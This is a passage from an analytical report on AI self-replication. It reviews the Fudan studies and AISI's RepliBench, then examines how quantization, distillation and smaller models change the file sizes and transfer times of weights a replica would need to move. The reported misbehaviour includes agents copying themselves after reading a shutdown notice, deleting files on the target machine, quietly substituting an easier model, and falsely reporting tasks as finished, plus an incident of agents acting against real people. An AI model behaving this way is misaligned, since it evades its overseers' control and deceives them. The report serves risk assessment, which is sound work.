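
### Thirty-two models in March 2025

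The Fudan group's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covered 32 models with 1.7 to 123 billion parameters. This time the agent had to send its code and weights to a separate container, a sealed-off environment that behaves much like another computer. Both containers were on one server with eight Nvidia A800 GPUs (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market), each with 80 GB of memory. The original agent's container had seven GPUs and the target had one.

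The researchers put the target's login details in the prompt. They also left some necessary packages off the software list, so the agent had to notice they were missing and install them. An attempt succeeded if the model server and the harness were both running in the target container and the replica answered a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten attempts, although the paper elsewhere puts the number at nine. None of the 15 models with fewer than 14 billion parameters succeeded, while 11 of the 17 larger ones did. Ten failures don't prove that a model can't do the task, since one that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about 6% of tests. But the fact that all 15 smaller models failed every attempt is fairly strong evidence that small models of that generation were poor at it.

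The next table gives results for five models from the two studies. Neither paper reports file sizes, so the sizes shown come from the size formula, and real files would be somewhat larger. The last column mixes results from two different tests, so it cannot be used to rank the models.

| Model | File at 16 bits | File at 4 bits | Upload of the 4-bit file at 20 megabits a second | Successes in ten attempts |
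|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6 GB | 7.4 GB | 49 minutes | 3 (March 2025) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 65.6 GB | 16.4 GB | 1 hour 49 minutes | 7 (March 2025) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 141 GB | 35.3 GB | 3 hours 55 minutes | 5 (December 2024) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 145 GB | 36.4 GB | 4 hours 2 minutes | 9 (December 2024) |
| Mistral Large 123B | 246 GB | 61.5 GB | 6 hours 50 minutes | 7 (March 2025) |

(The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 10% at 14 billion parameters. That may refer to Microsoft's Phi-4, which is about the same size as the smallest Qwen model in the table.)

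The 32B model did as well as one nearly four times its size. Across all 32 models, the success rate rose with scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability (correlation 0.69), and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. Newer models also did better than older ones of the same size. Llama 3.3 70B completed 32% more of the milestones on the way to a working replica than Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released less than five months earlier. Developers can evidently improve a model's ability to copy itself without making the file larger.

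### How hardware shaped the second study

The target container's single GPU limited which models the researchers could test and in what form. At 16 bits, neither of the 70B-class models in the table would fit in its 80 GB of memory, and Mistral Large would need three times that. The name of the script that started Mistral Large ends in "gptq", a common quantization method, so the researchers presumably used a 4-bit version. They also tested two smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but not R1 itself, whose 671 billion parameters would have taken up 336 GB even at 4 bits.

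The agents' time limit also depended on file size. The researchers allowed two hours for models above 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for the rest, and explained that the limit depended mainly on transfer time. Transfers between two containers on one server are quick, but a 20-megabit home line can send only 6 GB in 40 minutes and 18 GB in two hours. On that line, only the 32B model of the five in the table would have transferred in time, leaving its agent 11 minutes for everything else.

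The agents sent the files easily, transferring the whole folder with a single command in about 90% of cases. They spent most of their steps working out how to start the programs on the target machine. In a separate trial, the target had too little disk space, so Qwen 2.5 72B deleted existing files there to make room. GPU memory is a stricter limit, because an agent can't make room for weights that are larger than the GPU's total memory.

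### What the agents did not have to do

An obvious objection to both studies is that the agents already had access to the machines. In December they were copying themselves on a computer they were already using, and in March the prompt included login instructions. Their folders also contained scripts for starting the model and the harness. The agents only had to carry out a few dozen routine steps, such as listing files, copying a folder and installing a missing package. System administrators automate this kind of work with ordinary scripts, without AI.

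Neither study meets METR's definition of autonomous replication either, because no agent earned money or acquired its own computing power. The Fudan researchers accept that they tested something narrower. They treat acquiring resources as a separate ability, and point out that people already give agents access to other machines, for example to help manage servers. That defence is reasonable, but it means the result applies only to machines that someone has already given the agent access to. Air and colleagues did not combine break-ins with copying until May 2026.

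The studies' claim to have overturned the companies' findings is weaker. According to the March paper, OpenAI's o1 had failed the main tasks in its replication tests, one of which was to get Mistral 7B running in a container. In several runs it had quietly used an easier model instead. The Fudan group suspected that the companies' harnesses had failed to bring out what the models could do, and complained that the companies had not published enough detail for anyone to check. The suspicion may well be right, but the tasks also differed, since o1 had to set up an unfamiliar model while the Fudan agents could read their own start-up scripts.

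The March paper also describes a run in which Qwen 2.5 72B copied itself without an explicit instruction to do so. The researchers had the agent read a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and asked it to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation" and preserve ongoing processes. It copied the old version to another server. Since the request was to keep the system running, this shows at most that an agent may choose replication to carry out an ambiguous order, and is poor evidence that the model wanted to survive.

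The two Fudan studies showed that, under friendly conditions, a model needed at most 14 billion parameters to install a copy of itself. In 2023 it was still possible to think that any model competent enough to do this would be too large to spread far. At 16 bits, a 14B model takes up about 30 GB, which would fit on a well-equipped laptop. At 4 bits it would fit on a 16 GB gaming card, although the March paper does not report whether the 14B model succeeded in that form. The only clear evidence about 4-bit models of known size comes from the first run between two computers, which used a model five times as large. Small models have since become much better agents, so 14B is not a lasting minimum.

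### RepliBench and the parts of replication

The Fudan studies tested one task from start to finish. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, instead broke replication into separate abilities and tested each one in *RepliBench*. AISI worked backwards from a successful escape to identify what an agent would need at each stage, then created 20 families of tasks in four domains. They contain 86 individual tasks, though the announcement also gives the number as 65.

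| Domain | Example | Physical limit that the score does not reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Send a set of weights to another server despite security measures such as encryption | The size of the acting model's own weights |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, or pass an identity check | The price and supply of GPUs |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up copies across a network of machines, each able to do the same | How many real machines have enough memory |
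| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | The cost of keeping the hardware running for months |

Some tasks involve hardware choices, such as renting a server of a suitable size. But the copying tasks use weights supplied for the test, and AISI simulated cloud companies and payment services where it could. An agent running on a commercial model with trillions of parameters therefore gets the same credit for moving a given set of weights as an agent running on a small open-weight model. RepliBench measures the acting model's skills without testing whether that model could fit on hardware outside a data centre.

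AISI tested seven frontier models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, or on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. These scores allow for repeated attempts. The measure, called pass@10, is the chance that at least one attempt in ten succeeds. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

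which reaches 50% when *p* is only 6.7%. A model can therefore pass this mark on a task that it fails 14 times out of 15.

Whether that is too generous depends on the task. An agent that fails to start a model server can try again, as Qwen did in the Fudan log, but it may not get a second chance if it sets off an alarm while sending out weights. An escape also requires success at every stage. If there were four independent stages and the agent had a 50% chance at each even after retries, it would get through all four about 6% of the time.

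The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as using a cloud company's website, renting a server and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, which required convincing images of a face and an identity document. AISI expected this to change soon because image generators had improved since the tests. The models also had trouble getting weights past the more realistic defences and setting up durable copies of an agent from scratch.

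Some of the models may have been capable of more than their failures suggest. Several models reported finishing tasks they had not begun, ended a run early, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. This complicates AISI's main intended use of RepliBench. As with METR's tasks in 2023, failures were meant to be stronger evidence than successes, but a failure shows that a model can't replicate only if the model really tried.

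*SOCK* (2025), a smaller benchmark published in September, scores open-weight and commercial models on five command-line tasks and combines the results into a single self-replication score. RepliBench had appeared five months earlier, although *SOCK* describes itself as the first benchmark of its kind to its authors' knowledge.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025, and later findings

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used 11 of the 20 RepliBench families to compare models over time. The best model from early 2023 had an average success rate below 5% over ten attempts at each task, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60%. This measure is much stricter than pass@10, which would be nearly 100% for a model that succeeded in 60% of attempts at every task.

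In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at getting money and computing power, the early stages of replication, but still struggled to set up copies on new machines and keep them running. Much weaker models had set up copies in most of their attempts in the Fudan tests, probably because those tasks were easier. A Fudan agent had to start one replica on a prepared machine with its own scripts available, while an agent in RepliBench might have to deploy copies across several machines, and those copies had to be able to spread further.

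AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions at that point, because they would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. It had also seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. That finding did not cover other kinds of unauthorised behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a cyber security exercise in which agents acted against real people and organisations online in 10 of 122 runs. Staff discovered this after noticing unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems.

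Upload limits can't contain an open-weight model, so how far such models lag behind the best commercial ones also matters. The trends report put the gap in general ability at four to eight months. In 2026, AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber security tasks and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap on those tasks had been six to ten months. A leading open-weight model can still be far too large for a home computer, so a shorter lag does not by itself give an agent more machines to run on.

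## Smaller files and smaller machines, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, developers got the same ability out of fewer bytes by quantizing the weights, training small models on the output of large ones, and building mixture-of-experts models. All three methods have drawbacks, which the short exam questions in most tests don't reveal well.

### Rounding by hand

Quantization works on small groups of parameters. For each group, the software picks a step size, called the scale, that is large enough for a few evenly spaced values to span the group. It rounds each parameter to the nearest of those values and stores the result as a whole number, along with the group's scale. To run the model, the processor multiplies each whole number by its group's scale.

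Here are eight invented parameters. The largest is 0.42, and dividing it by 7 gives a scale of 0.06.

| Original | Divided by 0.06 | Stored as | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.42 |
| −0.13 | −2.17 | −2 | −0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.06 |
| −0.31 | −5.17 | −5 | −0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.22 | 3.67 | 4 | 0.24 |
| −0.20 | −3.33 | −3 | −0.18 |
| 0.10 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.12 |

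Four bits can represent 16 values, here −8 to 7, so every stored number fits. Rounding can't move a parameter by more than half the scale, or 0.03. At 16 bits each, the originals took up 128 bits. The rounded numbers take 32 bits and a 16-bit scale brings the total to 48, which is 6 bits per parameter rather than 4. Larger groups spread the cost of the scale more thinly:

bits per parameter = bits per rounded number + bits per scale ÷ parameters in the group

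With 32 parameters to a group, each parameter takes an average of 4.5 bits. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes a common older format for home computers that uses this layout.

Sharing one scale among thousands of parameters would save a little more space, but one unusually large parameter would make the others much less accurate. If the 0.42 in the table were 4.2, the scale would be 0.6, six of the other seven numbers would round to zero, and −0.31 would become −0.6. To save space while limiting this error, newer formats divide blocks of 256 parameters into smaller groups and round the scales as well.

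These formats use more bits per parameter than the numbers in their names. Going by the file sizes in Kurt's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the medium "4-bit" format averages 4.9 bits per parameter and the medium "3-bit" format averages 4.0.

### The cost on short questions

Removing one bit roughly doubles the scale and the typical rounding error. How much this harms the model depends on its size. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) quantized five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with GPTQ, a popular method that offsets the errors from parameters already rounded by adjusting those not yet rounded. The table gives the percentage of the original model's above-chance performance that each version kept, averaged over tests of common sense, knowledge and reasoning.

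| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Storing a model's weights at 8 bits causes no measurable loss in performance, and storing them at 4 bits causes little loss in models with at least 4 billion parameters. The smallest models lose far more, which makes it harder to fit a capable model onto a very small machine.

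At 3 bits, the loss in performance depends heavily on the quantization method. Across the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, going from 4 bits to 3 lowered performance by a median of 44 percentage points with plain rounding, 13 with GPTQ and 6 with a method that keeps outlying parameters at higher precision. Performance fell more on knowledge and reasoning than on common sense. Kurt also found uneven losses in Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest 3-bit format, its average over five tests fell only from 69.5 to 65.5, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 77.6 to 68.3. In the medium 4-bit format, its average fell by 0.3 points.

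Four bits is therefore a sensible default, and a larger model at 4 bits is usually a better use of space than a smaller one at 16. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9B model at 4 bits was more accurate, smaller and faster than a 4B model from the same family at 16 bits.

### Long inputs, code and tools

An agent copying itself would spend its time reading long logs, writing commands and recovering from errors, so tests of those abilities are more relevant than exam questions.

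The most worrying results for long inputs come from models released in 2024. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The average loss over all tasks was below one percentage point with 8-bit weights, and 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points with three 4-bit methods. Losses grew with input length. On one task that required finding facts in long texts, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with the worst 4-bit method, while Qwen 2.5 72B lost nothing with the same method, so a test on one model does not show that 4-bit weights are harmless in another.

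NVIDIA (2026) released a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B that scored 67.1 on a test of recall from long documents, compared with 65.5 for the 8-bit version. The difference is probably noise, but there is no sign of the large losses reported in 2025.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters as coding agents on competition problems. The agents could run their programs up to five times and revise them. Quantizing to 4 bits made the files about 3.4 times smaller, and no model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. This is limited evidence that quantization preserves accuracy, because the problems were so hard that the best model solved only 14% of them, even after the researchers left out a hard set that no model solved. The 32B model dropped to 11% with both 4-bit methods, which would be a substantial loss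 if it was not due to chance.

The change in how the agents worked was clearer. Over three rounds of 115 problems, the 7B model at 16 bits solved 17 without running code and 10 after running it. With one of the 4-bit methods, it solved none without running code and 25 after running it. Being able to test and revise apparently made up for weaker first attempts.

In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that such repairs can hide damage. They tested agents on simulated customer service tasks that require calling the right software tools and allow up to ten failed calls. Gemma 4 31B completed 66.7% of telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. When they counted only runs with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to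 16.7. Eight-bit weights caused no such increase.

This did not happen to every model. Qwen3.6-27B rarely called a missing tool at either 16 or 4 bits. Jang and colleagues conclude that quantization mostly makes a model repeat mistakes it already tended to make. A replica would lose little from quantization on a machine where errors do no harm, but one that has to avoid attention could not count on making ten mistakes unnoticed.

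A lower-precision model can also lose the time it saves per token by writing more tokens. In theory, a 4-bit model can write about twice as fast as an 8-bit one. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports that on some everyday coding and data-analysis tasks, 4-bit agents used a median of 66% more energy per completed task than 8-bit agents. They wrote more tokens, partly because they made malformed tool calls and reran tests that had already passed. When the precision that used less energy per token used more per completed task, it needed a median of 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens, enough to cancel most or all of a twofold gain in speed. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that models of 4 to 30 billion parameters also wrote longer and more repetitive reasoning after quantization.

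Some comparisons favour lower precision. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), a Qwen model's rate of recovery from broken tools was 35 points higher at 8 bits than at 4 bits with one prompt, but 50 points higher at 4 bits with another. When the wording of the instructions matters that much, a small study of quantized agents can easily show an effect in either direction.

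### Distillation

Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision. Distillation trains a separate, smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher).

In its simplest form, the teacher answers a large number of prompts and the student trains on the answers. A richer form also uses the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next, whereas the probabilities also show which alternatives were nearly as good. Training then reduces a measure of the difference between the two models' predictions:

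difference for one token = sum over all possible tokens of p(teacher) × log(p(teacher) ÷ p(student))

This is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. A student with far fewer parameters can't match them everywhere, so it learns common patterns well and rare facts badly.

One well-documented open-weight case is an 8B model that DeepSeek released in May 2025, made by training Qwen3 8B on reasoning written by DeepSeek's own 671B model, R1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the 8B model at 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, released ten months earlier, had scored 26% and 48%. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 81% and 85%. The 8B model came much closer to R1 in competition mathematics, scoring 86% to R1's 91% on the 2024 AIME. Its results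 are partly due to Qwen3 8B, which was already a good model before this training.

A student model can learn from text that its teacher model produces for any customer. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its first distilled models. If each had 5,000 tokens (an assumption), the set would take up about 18 GB as plain text, compared with 671 GB for R1's weights at 8 bits. An upload limit designed to stop someone from copying the weights is therefore much less effective against distillation. The student is still a new model, though, and somebody has to provide the GPUs to train it.

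Google's Gemma 4 is a more recent example. Google trained its predecessor, Gemma 3, by distillation, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method. The table shows selected scores from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page. The E2B and E4B models have 5.1 and 8 billion parameters in total, but over 40% of those are in lookup tables.

| Test | 31B | 12B | E4B | E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
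|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 80.0 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 29.1 |
| Tool use (Tau2) | 76.9 | 69.0 | 42.2 | 24.5 | 16.2 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 84.3 | 78.8 | 58.6 | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 85.2 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 19.5 | 5.2 | not given | not given | not given |
| Recall from 128,000 tokens (MRCR) | 66.4 | 43.4 | 25.4 | 19.1 | 13.5 |

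The 12B model keeps 90% of the 31B model's coding score and about as much of its tool use. It keeps only 65% of the long-context score and 27% of the score on HLE, which asks obscure questions written by specialists. (The Gemma 3 scores are without step-by-step reasoning, so some of the improvement comes from letting the newer models write more before they answer.)

### Total and active parameters

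In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always active. It has 25.2 billion parameters in total, but only 3.8 billion are active for any one token.

The choice of experts changes from token to token, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory. According to Google, the 4-bit weights take up 14.4 GB, not much less than the 17.5 GB for the 31B model, which is "dense", meaning that it uses every parameter for every token. But at 4.5 bits per parameter, the processor reads only about 2.1 GB per token for the mixture-of-experts model, compared with 17.3 GB for the dense one. The MacBook from the earlier table could therefore generate at most 178 tokens a second with the first and 22 with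 the second.

At 4.5 bits per parameter, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would take up about 69 GB. One 80 GB H100 could hold that with a little room for context, though Air and colleagues used two. The model could also run on a desktop computer with 96 GB of ordinary memory. Because it has only 10 billion active parameters, a memory bandwidth of 90 GB a second would allow up to 16 tokens a second, compared with 1.3 for a dense model of the same size. These models therefore help with storage indirectly, because they run acceptably from cheap memory that would be too slow for a dense model.

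A dense design may well be the better choice, though, for a model that has to copy itself to other machines. The table below uses scores published by Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | AA-LCR (long documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 10B | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 27B | 65.6 | 66.1 |
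| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 63.4 | 58.5 |

The dense 27B model comes within two points of a model four and a half times its size and beats the 35B model, which has only 3 billion active parameters. In Gemma 4, the dense 12B model likewise roughly equals the 26B-A4B in tool use and long-context recall with less than half the memory. Mixture-of-experts designs suit companies that have plenty of memory and want to serve many users quickly, but an agent looking for a machine to copy itself to would be short of memory.

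Some developers have started to accept more computing time in exchange for smaller files. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026. *思維機器實驗室推開源模型 20GB容量支援地端運算* (葉, 2026) reports that the model has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active, and a file of about 20 GB. It stores 24 layers but runs the middle 12 three times for every token, which gives it the depth of a 48-layer model. Repeating layers takes no extra storage, but it does take extra time, since the processor probably has to read the repeated layers again on each pass. The company recommends a computer with at least 32 GB of memory, and *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model running on a laptop.

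### The same skill in 2024 and late 2026

Smaller models can now reach a given level of skill. Epoch AI lists scores of 47% on GPQA Diamond and 70% on MMLU-Pro for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model in early 2024. It lists the same scores for Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model from September 2024 that copied itself in the second Fudan study. The nearest match among the Gemma 4 models is E4B, with 58.6% and 69.4%.

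The next table compares the two and adds Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which is much more capable (82% and 83%). The size of 4.5 bits per parameter includes the scales. The last column gives the upper limit on the MacBook with 64 GB of memory.

| Model | Bits per parameter | File | Memory with 16,000 tokens of context | Upload at 20 megabits a second | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B (2024) | 16 | 65.6 GB | 70 GB | 7 hours 17 minutes | does not fit |
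| Qwen 2.5 32B (2024) | 4.5 | 18.5 GB | 23 GB | 2 hours 3 minutes | 21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | 4.5 | 4.5 GB | about 5 GB | 30 minutes | 150 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (2026) | 4.5 | 14.2 GB | 15 GB | 1 hour 35 minutes | 178 |

The file in the third row is almost fifteen times smaller than the one in the first. Quantization accounts for a factor of 3.6, and people could already quantize models in 2024, so the fair comparison is between the second and third rows. The third row's file is about four times smaller than the second's, and its maximum possible speed is seven times higher. E4B's speed gain would be smaller in practice because it reasons at length before answering. Someone who kept the file size roughly constant would have moved from Qwen 2.5 32B to 26B-A4B, which scores about as well on these two tests as o3, OpenAI's leading model of April 2025.

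For the smallest machines, Google also offers E4B in a mobile format that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights and needs about 2.5 GB. This version would fit on the 4 GB television box, although the box's slow memory would limit the model to around 5 tokens a second. In 2024, a model with these scores needed a good graphics card or an expensive laptop.

The factor of four depends heavily on the starting point. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, had 14.7 billion parameters and already scored 57.5% and 71%. Compared with Phi-4, the file has shrunk by less than half. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry analysis firm, describes a big step within 2024, when Qwen 2.5 72B came close to GPT-4o with about a sixth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B.

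Exam scores may also be the wrong thing to hold fixed. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise for particular tests. The change looks larger on coding and tool use, which matter more to an agent. Gemma 4 E2B, released about a year after Gemma 3 27B, beats it on both with less than a fifth of the parameters. My best reading of these figures is a range from two to five, with the higher end more relevant to self-replication.

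### Limits that remain

Inference software can also quantize the key-value cache, which quantizing the weights does not shrink. *D-Quant* (2026) stores each cached number in 2.26 bits instead of 16. On a test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.9 with the compressed cache and 89.7 without. At 2.26 bits per number, the 17.2 GB cache that this type of model needs for 128,000 tokens would shrink to 2.4 GB. Small models' poor use of long contexts is therefore becoming a bigger problem than the memory those contexts need. E4B scored only 25% on the recall test in the Gemma table.

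The number of bits per parameter also has a lower limit, though nobody knows exactly where it is. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary quantization to 2 bits destroys nearly all of a model's ability. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the damage in two sizes of Qwen3 to the model failing to find a route to the answer or to commit to one.

Further training can restore some of the ability a model loses to quantization. Developers can use the original model as the teacher and the quantized version as the student. *QATFactory* (2026), for example, builds its training data by pairing prompts with the unquantized model's answers. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applied this kind of training to models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters at 1.9 and 2.8 bits. The quantized models scored zero on all five mathematics and coding tests before the training. Afterwards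 they recovered well on short answers, but less well as the required answers got longer. This suggests that the training may help less with agents, which have to build on their own output for thousands of tokens.

In November 2026 the company PrismML released Bonsai 2.5, a 27B model in which each weight has one of three values. According to the headline of ITBear's *PrismML推出三值量化27B模型 手机电脑可本地运行* (2026), it can run on phones and personal computers. Three values need at least 1.58 bits, so the weights would take up about 5.3 GB before adding scales, a little more than E4B at 4.5 bits. If the model kept most of a 27B model's ability on long tasks, it would lower the sizes in the table again. Results for smaller models at similar precision are a reason to doubt that it does until someone has tested it as an agent.

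Knowledge is probably the hardest thing to compress. Gemma 4 E2B beats Gemma 3 27B at science questions, coding, tool use and long-context recall, but scores nearly eight points lower on MMLU-Pro. It also does worse on a multilingual version of the older MMLU knowledge test (67.4 versus 70.7). A small model can learn to reason step by step, but it has too few parameters to store millions of obscure facts.

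An agent with an internet connection can look up some of the facts missing from its model. Google DeepMind reports that web search raised the 26B-A4B model's score on HLE from 8.7% to 17.2%, close to the 19.5% that the 31B model scored without search. Searching fills up the context and takes time, so it is a much less convenient substitute on a slow machine with little memory.

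## Small models as agents, 2024 to 2026

A model that fits on a small machine may still fail to copy itself to another. Installing a replica takes a long series of commands, most of which depend on earlier ones, and a model that answers single questions well can easily make a mistake in one of them.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of them have to succeed, and each succeeds with the same independent chance *p*. Then

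chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

| Success per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% would be a modest gain on an exam, but it more than doubles the chance of completing 20 steps without an error. A small model can therefore do nearly as well as a large one on short questions and much worse on long tasks.

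The formula underestimates how often agents that correct themselves succeed, because it treats the first mistake as the end of the task. In the Fudan log from November 2024, Qwen 2.5 72B made repeated syntax errors and still had a working replica after more than 30 steps. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts. Without repairs, finishing 30 steps 90% of the time would require 99.6% of steps to go right, and the log shows a much higher error rate than that allows.

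Repairs are easy to add to the calculation. If the agent notices a failed step with probability *d* and tries again, then

chance of completing a step = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p) × d)

Checking its own work can help a small model as much as making fewer mistakes. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time. If it also notices four in five of its mistakes and retries those steps, it eventually completes 99% of steps and finishes the task 81% of the time. An agent that fails one step in five would still finish 78% of the time if it noticed 95% of its failures, and it would need about five extra tries per task.

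With repairs, though, the formula overestimates the chance of success. Some mistakes can't be undone, as when one of the Fudan agents shut down the server that was running its own model. The formula also treats each try as independent, but a model that has misread an error message will probably misread it again. Retries also fill up the context, and small models are poor at finding information in a long context.

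An average success rate per step does not show how often an agent finishes a task, which only tests of whole tasks can measure. For example, two agents could both get 95% of steps right on a 20-step task. One might always fail the same step and get the other 19 right, so it never finishes. The other might get every step right in 95% of runs and every step wrong in the rest, so it finishes 95% of the time.

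### Scores on whole tasks

Small models have become much better at tool-use tests since early 2025. Scores on one such test, Tau2, rose from 16% to 77% between March 2025 and April 2026 for Google's Gemma models of around 30 billion parameters, partly because the newer model reasons before acting.

The best recent evidence comes from models of 26 to 27 billion parameters. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026, and 凤凰网科技's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026) compares it with Qwen3.6-27B, from earlier that year. In November, RadixArk released DaisyRose-27B, a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B. Le Fil IA's *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B, un modèle de 27 milliards de paramètres* (2026) gives its scores, and each is the better of a 16-bit and an 8-bit run. The figure for Inkling 2 Mini, the 26B model that runs some of its layers three times, comes from Thinking Machines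 Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026).

| Test (percent) | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | DaisyRose-27B | Inkling 2 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 75.5 | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | not given | 5.6 | 12.0 | not given |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5 | 61.7 | not given | not given |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 | not given | 91.3 | 94.7 | not given |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | not given | 42.2 | 46.2 | 48.2 |
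| JobBench | 21.8 | 33.4 | not given | not given |

Of these benchmarks, Terminal-Bench is the most relevant to self-replication, because agents use a command line for tasks like building software or configuring a server. In SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, agents change existing software, and JobBench covers professional work.

Alibaba raised its 27B model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score by nearly ten points, and its JobBench score by half, without adding parameters. Longer training, which does not make a model's file larger, has probably helped small models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that developers were training recent open-weight models on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. That is roughly 400 tokens per parameter.

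The table also shows how much scores depend on the version of the test. Qwen3.8-27B gets 61.7% on one version of SWE-bench Pro and 91.3% on the next, so scores from different versions can't be compared. On Terminal-Bench it gets 73.0% on version 2.1 and 5.6% on version 4.1. From the first Terminal-Bench score alone, a reader could conclude that a 27B model is a competent system administrator, and from the second, that it is nearly useless.

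High scores also require generating many tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives both Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Qwen3.8-27B generated an average of 110,000 tokens per task. That would take about an hour and a half at the 20 tokens a second that Qiu and colleagues measured on a MacBook Pro. It would take about 33 minutes on the gaming card that ran a 3-bit version at 56 tokens a second, assuming the 3-bit version generated no more tokens per task.

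Thinking Machines says that repeating layers lets Inkling 2 Mini reach the right answer with fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 tokens per task, 38% more than Qwen3.8-27B, but took 9 minutes instead of 38 because it uses far fewer parameters for each token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28 on the same index at 15 cents a task, so the best models of this size still fall well short of a cheap commercial model.

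### From the frontier to one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single consumer GPU perform as well as the best models anywhere did 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch first worked out the largest model that would fit on the best gaming card of the time. It assumed 4-bit weights at 0.54 bytes per parameter, a cache for 8,000 tokens of context, and about 2 GB for other software. This gave limits of 28 billion parameters on a 24 GB card and 40 billion on a 32 GB card. Epoch then plotted scores against release dates for the best models within those limits and for the best models of any kind, and fitted a straight line to each set. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

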